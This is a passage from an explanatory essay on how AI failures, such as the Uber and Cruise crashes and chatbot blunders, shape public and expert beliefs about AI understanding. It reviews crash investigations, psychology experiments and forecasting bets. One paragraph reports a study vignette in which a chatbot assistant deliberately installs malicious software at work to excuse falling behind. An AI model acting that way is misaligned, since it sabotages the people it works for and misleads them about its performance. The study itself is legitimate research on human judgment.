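Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and avoid or soften collisions at up to 43 mph. The car was traveling slightly faster than that for most of its approach. The operator had looked down toward her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgment.

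### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a pedestrian crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her without braking first and then fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet with her underneath.

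Most of the public evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) that contains two reports the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's report. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into a single timeline. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advised readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

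The software tracked the pedestrian correctly for over half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognized her only intermittently. It braked just before impact because something was in the road ahead. At that moment, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly inferred that she had hit the side of the car.

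This mistake mattered because Cruise had designed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian but to pull over after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept it from recognizing this, so it set off again after less than a tenth of a second. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't identify or track them. The car stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. According to Cruise's recall notice, published by NHTSA, the software could respond in the same wrong way after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

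Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate. Koopman was more critical of the first collision. The car had more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. When the Nissan threw her back into that lane, she was about 21.5 feet away, and Koopman noted that braking immediately would have avoided hitting her. Hard braking from 18.4 mph takes about 13 feet, which left roughly 0.3 seconds to react, enough for a computer but not for a person.

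The first news stories wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise focused on correcting them and showed reporters a video that omitted the dragging. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but in most meetings with officials the company relied on a video to reveal it, and bad internet connections disrupted several showings. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later. Coverage of the investigation may not have been much better. The blogger Luu read five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report, skimmed the report itself, and concluded that four of the stories were probably written by people who hadn't read it.

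### What commentators concluded

Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, wrote in VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018) that the Tempe crash was "by far the biggest pin punching through the AI bubble". He was struck that the system had spent seconds trying to identify the obstacle in front of it when it should have just avoided it. He thought a person would react first and identify the obstacle later.

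Piekniewski's main complaint holds up well, although the software acted on whatever classification it had at each moment rather than waiting for a final one. He also cited adversarial examples to argue that image classifiers only seem to understand images because they exploit spurious patterns. The Tempe crash doesn't support this argument, because the classifications in the NTSB's timeline came from radar and lidar, which use radio waves and laser light, rather than from photographs.

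The changing classifications are still the best evidence from any of these crashes that a machine lacked understanding. Someone who can't tell whether a shape in the dark is a bicycle or a car still knows it is the same thing that was farther to the left a second ago. Uber's software discarded that information, so it had no adequate internal model of the scene. Fink's complaint that the technology couldn't anticipate how people behave fits this crash better than Broussard's claim that self-driving cars don't know how to see, since the sensors detected Herzberg in time.

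But discarding an object's history when its classification changed was a design choice, which Uber reversed after the crash. The crash is therefore strong evidence about Uber's software in 2018 and much weaker evidence about what machines can understand.

In the Cruise crash five years later, another company's software also lost track of a person, and Koopman said the car behaved as if it had forgotten her. The same weakness in two separately built systems suggests a common problem, though both crashes are famous because they went so badly and may not be typical.

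After the Cruise crash, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, said in Marketplace's *Progress toward driverless car future hits brakes* (2023) that self-driving cars "have no knowledge, they don't reason". She had already argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that neither self-driving cars nor language models can understand a situation, because both make statistical guesses.

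Two lesser-known crashes in that article support her argument better than the famous ones. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected correct lidar data. In June 2022, another Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn, though that car was going too fast to do so. Both errors suggest a poor model of how vehicles move. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard tracking history and delay braking, so that crash is weak evidence about statistical guessing.

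In all three famous crashes, a person also made a serious error. The truck driver didn't yield, Uber's operator was looking at a phone, and the Nissan's driver hit a pedestrian without braking. Nobody concluded that people don't understand what cars and pedestrians are, because inattention is a good explanation for human error. Inattention can't explain the error by Uber's software, which was processing data about Herzberg the whole time.

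Some commentators have also drawn conclusions about AI in general. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus argued that if self-driving is this hard after more than $100 billion of investment, hopes of soon building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) are probably "wildly unrealistic". But driving demands very high reliability. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a system could handle nearly every situation well and still be too dangerous to sell.

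### Public opinion before and after

AAA, a motoring organization, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the Tempe crash.

The crash may well have caused much of this increase, but the surveys can't establish that. Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in California, killing its driver, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two crashes. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data had broken the day before the Tempe crash and could have reduced trust in technology companies generally. The surveys also had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't heard about the crashes. Fear had been even higher in early 2017, at 78%, and had fallen 15 points within a year, so it could evidently change a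 lot without a famous crash.

*Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa et al., 2021) compared Twitter posts from before and after the 2018 crashes and found that negative ones became more common. But studies of social media can count a post as negative merely because it reports a death, even if its author's opinion hasn't changed.

In later AAA surveys, which also let people say they were unsure, fear of self-driving cars did not simply follow crashes. The share who were afraid rose from 55% in early 2022 to 68% in early 2023, although no crash as famous as Tempe had happened in between. It was 66% in early 2024, after the Cruise crash, and fell to 61% in early 2025, when 13% said they would trust a self-driving car.

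None of these figures measures beliefs about understanding. Someone may fear self-driving cars because they think the software can't tell what a pedestrian is, or because they think it usually can but not reliably enough to risk their life.

### Crashes per mile

The safety of self-driving cars depends on how often they injure people per mile, and a single crash gives very little information about that rate. By the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. According to Cruise's filing, the San Francisco crash was the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. One injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per million miles to one per 200 million.

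Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

Such comparisons call for caution. Waymo is evaluating itself and chooses where and in what conditions its cars drive. The human figures depend on police reports, which miss some crashes, so analysts must estimate how many. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so beating the average is easier than beating a sober person in a new car. And 270 million miles is too few for a good comparison of deaths, since human drivers would cause only about three over that distance at the national rate.

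These objections could shrink Waymo's safety advantage, but only very large errors would eliminate it. If Waymo counted its own crashes correctly, the human injury rate it used would have to be more than five times too high for its cars and human drivers to be equally safe.

A low crash rate is weak evidence of understanding. A car can avoid many collisions by driving slowly, keeping its distance and braking quickly, even if it understands little about its surroundings. A drunk driver may be far more dangerous than such a car, despite understanding the road well when sober. Crash counts also don't show why a crash happened. The NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, in Santa Monica. The injury counts the same whether the software misjudged what the student would do or the car had no time to stop.

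Crash rates also leave out errors that don't cause a crash. In 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

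These incidents fit a warning Marcus repeated in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that edge cases, or unusual situations, often confuse machine learning systems. Most drivers would realize that police cars holding back traffic meant they should stop, even if they had never seen that particular closure. Without the logs of the car that tried to go around them, outsiders can't tell whether it didn't recognize this or recognized it but failed to act on it.

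## How people generalize from one AI error

Experiments can separate the effect of an AI error from that of other news because researchers randomly decide who sees which error, which wasn't possible in the surveys taken after the self-driving crashes. Psychologists were running experiments on vivid information decades before ChatGPT came out, and they found smaller effects than most people would guess.

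### Vividness and single cases

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one of their examples, people said that more English words begin with K than have it as their third letter. Tversky and Kahneman thought the opposite was true, and that words beginning with K only seem more common because they are easier to recall. For the same reason, someone who remembers the AI answer that suggested putting glue on pizza, but none of the dull, correct answers, could overestimate how often chatbots talk nonsense.

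Vivid information should be more persuasive if it is easier to remember, but researchers have struggled to show this. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal likewise reported in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) that vividness often had no effect on attitudes and sometimes made a message less persuasive. One proposed reason is that striking details distract people from the argument.

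A later analysis, Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), found more support for vividness. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw the vivid version would have a more favorable attitude than a random person who saw the plain version about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. The true effect may be smaller, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported null results without the figures behind them. Some of the largest effects also came from experiments that compared testimonials with neutral information, which may have tested something other than vividness.

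Testimonials might work because people give single cases too much weight compared with statistics. Freling, Saini and Yang state in *Involved but Inaccurate* (2014) that people often rely on anecdotes instead of more accurate statistics. In a 1977 study by Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett, a few students' spoken comments about courses influenced other students' choices more than average ratings did. *Beyond the Obvious* cites this study as evidence that vivid information carries disproportionate weight, but the comments may have mattered because they came from individuals. A clean test of vividness would present the same information in vivid and plain forms, whereas a single case and a statistic contain different information.

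A screenshot of an AI blunder is vivid, and it shows only a single case. If it misleads people, the older research suggests that this is probably more because they ignore how often the system gets things right than because the blunder is vivid. None of the AI experiments described below varied how vividly the same error was presented, but several tested whether people's reactions depend on the kind of task the AI failed.

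### Why an easy failure looks so bad

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, start from how people judge each other. Suppose a strong student gets 2% of easy questions and 50% of hard questions wrong, while a weak student gets 20% and 80% wrong. The weak student is 10 times as likely as the strong one to miss an easy question, but only 1.6 times as likely to miss a hard one. So it makes sense to learn more about a student from failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and more from success on a hard question than on an easy one.

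(The paper's formal version of this assumption has the inequality for failures backwards, but its predictions follow the intuitive version.)

Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. When λ is 1, a person expects AI to struggle with exactly the tasks that people struggle with. Such a person will treat a failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability in general, even if the task happens to be hard for AI.

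Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice math problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults they recruited online, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. They then asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had answered particular problems correctly, and 222 others to predict whether a randomly chosen person had.

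People expected ChatGPT to do better than a person but to struggle with the same problems. Their average prediction for ChatGPT fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. Their expectation was reasonable, since nobody had told them that ChatGPT's errors didn't track how hard the problems were for people, but it made them too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones.

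In the next part, about 800 people predicted ChatGPT's performance on a hard problem, saw its answer to one other problem, and revised their prediction. Predictions fell more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one. The gap was about 5 percentage points in the researchers' regression. It was about 11 points when people judged another person, but the samples are too small to establish that the gap is really smaller for AI. Difficulty mattered more after successes. A success on a hard problem raised predictions for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

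So projection can make people overconfident in AI as well as dismissive of it. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people repeatedly choose between an AI and a random person to solve two types of math problem, with these success rates:

| | Random person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | 78% | 66% |
| High-school problems | 23% | 66% |

Participants saw the result of each choice. After 60 rounds, they made a final choice for 10 problems of each type. The best plan was to use the AI only for the high-school problems, but when the researchers presented the AI as a humanlike assistant named Morgan, 34% of participants used it for everything. When they described the same AI as a "black box", only 15% did. Presumably, people have less reason to expect a black box to have humanlike strengths and weaknesses.

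Each group had fewer than 60 people, however, and an earlier, larger sample had shown the drop in using AI for everything but no increase in choosing the best plan. Using AI for everything was also a small mistake, since it would produce about 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best plan and 10.1 without AI.

### Equally useless answers

The experiment closest to a viral blunder involved Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a set of answers that people have checked in advance. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question from the one asked.

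Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs in which users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers, but one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. For example, one user who asked which car seat brand to buy got advice on where in the car to install the seat, while another got advice on brands of baby food. Other parents had rated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand each question the way the AI did.

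The researchers then showed 905 parents and expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half of the participants saw useless answers of the understandable kind, and the rest saw the bizarre kind. Trust in the chatbot fell 75% more after the bizarre answers. At the end, everyone could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was the choice of 49% of those who had seen understandable errors and 39% of those who had seen bizarre ones. In the three weeks after the experiment, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, which is only about 15 and 6 people.

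This is good evidence that people punish an answer for being absurd as well as for being useless. Dreyfuss and Raux also argue that the participants drew the wrong conclusion, since Dewey was highly accurate overall and its bizarre errors were not especially informative. But the participants didn't know that, and chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food might well be worse on average than chatbots that confuse two questions about car seats, in which case some extra distrust would be sensible. The experiment also had no group that judged a human adviser, so it can't show that people applied a human standard to the chatbot.

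People project their own preferences onto AI, as well as their sense of what is difficult. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic decisions, such as choosing between risky and safe rewards, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen, about as strongly as when they predicted other people's choices. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

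### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalize from a language model's performance in one subject to its performance in very different ones. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

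For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. Seeing a correct answer about a TV sitcom, for instance, didn't change how well they expected the system to do at arithmetic. This counts against the idea that any absurd error makes people dismiss a whole system.

When people did generalize, wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict when people would change their minds, and applied it to 10,000 random pairs of questions. It predicted an average chance of a change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high because the researchers deliberately collected extra examples of pairs that changed people's minds, but the survey data show the same pattern of wrong answers having more influence.

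Some of the program's predictions look like human projection. A correct answer to a basic question about color is unlikely to change people's minds about whether a model can answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to. Many people responded to the strawberry error this way. This reasoning is a poor guide to systems that find different things difficult than we do. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested, for example, solved logic problems but miscounted mugs.

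Successes misled people too. After seeing Meta's language model Llama-2 70B correctly work out which position a soccer player ended up in after some swaps, people became more confident about a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong. Vafa and colleagues estimated how well eight models would do on the questions people trusted them with. GPT-4 came first if people relied on a model whenever they were more than 50% sure of its answer, but last if they needed to be 99% sure, because its successes had made people too confident. The gap at 99% was tiny (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the calculation used predicted beliefs rather than people's actual decisions.

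*Cognitive Dark Matter* suggests why human intuitions work so badly here. People monitor and correct their own work, so someone who can do a hard task usually catches simple slips. Current AI models are weaker at this, so their success on a hard task is less reliable evidence that they will avoid simple mistakes.

### Bids for a diagram tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, preregistered the prediction that errors on easy tasks would put people off more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly.

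More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a small gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single result, whereas Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten and then a summary. With ten results, people could learn where the tool failed and had less need to guess from human difficulty.
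- Dreyfuss and Raux always asked about a hard problem. Anthis and colleagues took bids on both simple and complex diagrams. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on the others, leaving the average unchanged.
- Dreyfuss and Raux asked for a prediction, whereas Anthis and colleagues asked for money. When Anthis and colleagues asked how useful participants expected AI to be, easy errors did lower the ratings more than hard ones (p = 0.036), though this was not the outcome they had based their main prediction on.

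The results may not conflict. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, a drop in the tool's success rate from 90% to 50% lowered bids by only 6 cents. At that rate, the 5-point penalty for an easy failure in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment would lower a bid by less than 1 cent, well below the differences of about 5 cents that Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect. Their study is good evidence against a large penalty for easy errors in this setting, but it can't rule out a small one.

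Leaving a box out of a diagram is much less absurd than giving baby food advice to someone buying a car seat. The parenting experiment varied how strange the errors were, and Anthis and colleagues varied how complex the task was. Neither experiment tested strange answers to easy tasks, the usual combination in viral failures.

### From one system to others

People can also generalize from one AI to AI as a whole. Researchers first studied a narrower reaction, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake stop relying on it more readily than they would stop relying on a person who made one. People who hadn't seen the algorithm or the person perform had no clear preference between the two.

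In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung examined how learning about one algorithm's failure affects what people expect from another. They were interested in government systems like one in Arkansas that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care. In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, some of which used real news articles, people generalized more readily from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. The researchers call this algorithmic transference.

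Longoni and colleagues think people generalize from one AI error because they see algorithms as all alike, much as they tend to see members of groups they don't belong to. In their study, 300 people rated how much various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7. Algorithms averaged 1.86 and humans 5.34. The researchers consider the view that algorithms are all alike mistaken, because government agencies get their systems from many suppliers.

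Generalizing from one AI's error to another's is more defensible with chatbots, because leading language models learn from similar text and often share errors. Four of them, for example, told Kévin to walk to the car wash. A person who sees one chatbot fail therefore has some reason to expect the same from another, and probably more reason than a person who sees one stranger fail has to expect it from the next. A chatbot's failure is much weaker evidence about a self-driving car. Longoni and colleagues studied systems with similar jobs, so their results don't show that people generalize that far.

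Other work suggests that people do generalize to unrelated systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a "one bad apple" experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The paper's own experiment, with 240 participants, tracked beliefs about a single AI across grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

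Biswas and colleagues also found that people changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, in which a few errors can destroy trust. But their participants gave estimates after seeing a run of successes and failures, which is unlike hearing about one spectacular error. If people also update too little during ordinary use, even a regular user whose chatbot is nearly always right may be slow to give up a low opinion formed from screenshots of errors.

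A bad act by one AI can also affect how people judge the morals of other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with 720 people, this lowered their moral opinion of similar assistants, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants were asked about AIs or humans in general. They thought worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was a person.

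The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are. A simpler explanation is that everyone has known many people, so one more bad one barely changes their view of people in general, whereas most have known few AIs. The double standard applied only to judgments of the group. In the second study, participants judged the AI Ezal itself less harshly than the human Ezal.

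### Trust, use and understanding

None of these experiments directly measured whether people believe an AI understands anything. The closest measure is predicted accuracy, because people who expect a system to fail at many related tasks doubt that it understands those tasks, if understanding means reliable, flexible performance. In Dreyfuss and Raux's math experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered predicted accuracy by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

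Trust and use are less direct evidence of whether people think a machine understands. Anthis and colleagues point out that people readily rely on calculators even though calculators are nothing like humans, and presumably few people think a calculator understands arithmetic. Someone could also believe that a chatbot understands parenting well and still choose the articles because they are easier to check. Moral judgments are even less direct evidence. Manoli and colleagues asked how likely an AI was to save someone in danger at its own expense, and a person could answer "not at all" while thinking that the AI understood the danger perfectly.

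The experiments provide even less evidence about whether a failure changes people's beliefs about an AI's internal models or its grasp of what words refer to. A parent who stopped trusting Dewey after the baby food answer may have decided that it had no idea what a car seat was, or merely that its search function was bad. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about each sense of understanding separately, before and after they saw the same error.

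Researchers would also have to measure beliefs long after the error. Most of these studies measured them within minutes, and the longest follow-up, three weeks in Dreyfuss and Raux, recorded only whether people used the chatbot. People who laughed in 2024 when Google's AI suggested putting glue on pizza have had years to forget it, see other blunders, or use a chatbot that works.

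## Expert forecasts of AI capability

Researchers know far more than most people about how AI systems fail, but some of their knowledge is out of date. In 2021, Bowman complained that papers on language processing kept citing the failures of old systems as if current ones shared them. Bowman called this underclaiming, which means describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows.

Underclaiming, or understating what current systems can do, can easily lead to bad forecasts. A failure shows what a system could do on one date, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast systems are improving. Someone who mistakes a three-year-old failure for a current one misjudges both current capability and the rate of improvement, because they miss three years of progress.

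### Old failures cited as current limits

Bowman's main example is the reading test that Jia and Liang published in 2017. They added distracting text to passages without changing the right answers, which fooled many of the best programs of the time but not people. Later programs did much better. The scores below are out of 100, with partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one:

| Program | Year | Original passages | First altered set | Second altered set |
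|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the first altered set, systems went from 61 points short of a perfect score to 31 points short in two years. Yet in an award-winning 2020 paper, Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence that "current deep learning systems" are unpredictable on examples unlike their training data. Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

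Linzen's claim was out of date, but it had some basis. The distracting text still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. Someone who cited the 2019 scores could have said that distractions were still a problem, but a quickly shrinking one.

Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers analyzing pretrained language models from a major 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model newer than summer 2019. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median gap was two years.

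Some of this delay is reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and an earlier finding is easier to reproduce on the model that produced it. But as a result, anyone who reviews the literature will compare the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones, and the weaknesses may look bad enough to discredit the successes.

Ten papers is a small sample, and Bowman chose the misleading citations as examples, so they don't show how common such citations were. Bowman also didn't check whether they changed anyone's forecasts. Researchers were also overclaiming at the time. Bowman cites a prominent paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity, a claim that later studies found to be severely exaggerated.

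### Winograd schemas

Anyone who relied on old results would have been badly wrong about Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed as a test in 2011. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences containing a pronoun that seems to require common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A program therefore can't get both versions right by always choosing the first noun.

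Levesque suggested that a program would need common sense to do well on Winograd schemas. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first program to beat chance on the original examples scored 57.1% in 2018, compared with about 50% for guessing. The following year, a program built on the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%. A researcher could reasonably have predicted slow progress from the first seven years of results, but that forecast would have been wrong within a year.

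BERT scored slightly below chance on another version of the test, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Bowman pointed out that the two models are so similar in design that researchers could usually have run their analyses of BERT on DeBERTa without changes.

Davis and Marcus were among those who accepted that programs had beaten the test. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) described the winning programs as large language models with extra training on problems of this kind, and still considered common sense unsolved. In their view, the test was easier to beat without common sense than Levesque had hoped.

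That may well be right, since a program can learn which nouns usually go with which adjectives. But if programs could easily solve the schemas without common sense, their earlier failures were never good evidence that a lack of common sense was holding them back.

### Retests of Marcus's examples

In a January 2020 article, Marcus concluded from GPT-2's errors that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Alexander's *My Bet* reports that in June 2022 a newer version of GPT-3 correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. Alexander also tried a similar question for each prompt and found no sign that OpenAI had patched the published ones.

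Alexander expected bigger models to keep fixing such errors within a year or two. Marcus replied that there had been "zero qualitative change." He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4.

Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected them to find many failures. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it answered all 15 of the old prompts correctly. One reader doubted that GPT-4 had memorized the answers, because the earlier blog posts contained only GPT-3's wrong ones. Readers also found new errors, such as GPT-4 misidentifying the third word of a sentence.

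Alexander correctly predicted that the published errors would go away, and Marcus that new ones would be easy to find. Marcus's prediction was very likely to come true whether or not GPT-4 had a model of the world, because two experts who spend a day trying to break an imperfect system will usually succeed.

They disagreed more about what the trend meant. Alexander noted that GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. He guessed that the human brain has the equivalent of 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3, though he called the guess irresponsible. Since the larger of these two small systems was better, he didn't see how anyone could conclude that a much larger one would never be good enough. He thought there was a close to 50% chance that scale alone would produce humanlike reasoning.

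Marcus thought the errors showed that the ability to model the world was missing altogether. Alexander tested this reasoning by putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%. One child proves little, but nobody would have predicted from her wrong answers that she would never learn to reason.

Alexander also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and might do better on them than a ten-year-old. On Humanity's First Exam in November 2026, the top models were rarely wrong on a single try, but they were less reliable across repeated tries and variants. It is debatable whether that counts as "few" errors, and no ten-year-olds took the test for comparison.

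### The wager on pictures

Alexander's bet was about AI-generated images. In 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 usually drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. For example, it put lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. A reader named Vitor thought this inability to handle meaning was "the very heart of the issue" and that solving it might be as hard as building human-level AI.

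They bet $100 on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its beak perches on a woman's shoulder. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

He announced victory after only three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but had to retract it when professional data labelers disagreed. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the later results:

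| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Data labelers at Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Data labelers at Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the bet's official judge agreeing that he had won |

The scores depend somewhat on the judge. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, for example, gave that model four out of five.

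The standard was also low. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65) of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, and so about a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did much better than the standard required, getting every picture right on the first try.

Optimists also made mistakes. Prediction market users gave a 62% chance that a model would pass by the end of 2023. In 2022, Alexander imagined that DALL-E 3 would be a much bigger version of its predecessor and would solve all of these problems, but it passed only two prompts. His win shows that the errors went away, but not that size alone removed them, because the bet allowed any kind of model.

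Vitor conceded. According to *Open Thread 390*, he complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms and twice declared victory without consulting him, and Alexander apologized.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. He had thought the bet was "stupid" from the start, because a company can train a model on any public prompts. When he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row.

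Training on the famous prompts can't explain all of the improvement. In the same article, Marcus reported that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2 and correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. Alexander had found a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong. By then, Marcus and Alexander mostly disagreed about what to call a system that could combine three or four things but not ten. Vitor had originally made a stronger claim, which was wrong.

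Marcus predicted that people would still easily find such errors at the end of 2027, because he thinks language models are limited by their design. He has another bet with the same end date against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. They agreed on odds of 10 to 1, and they took the criteria from Marcus's own essays, so it will be harder for him to say afterward that the test was poor.

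### What the critics got right

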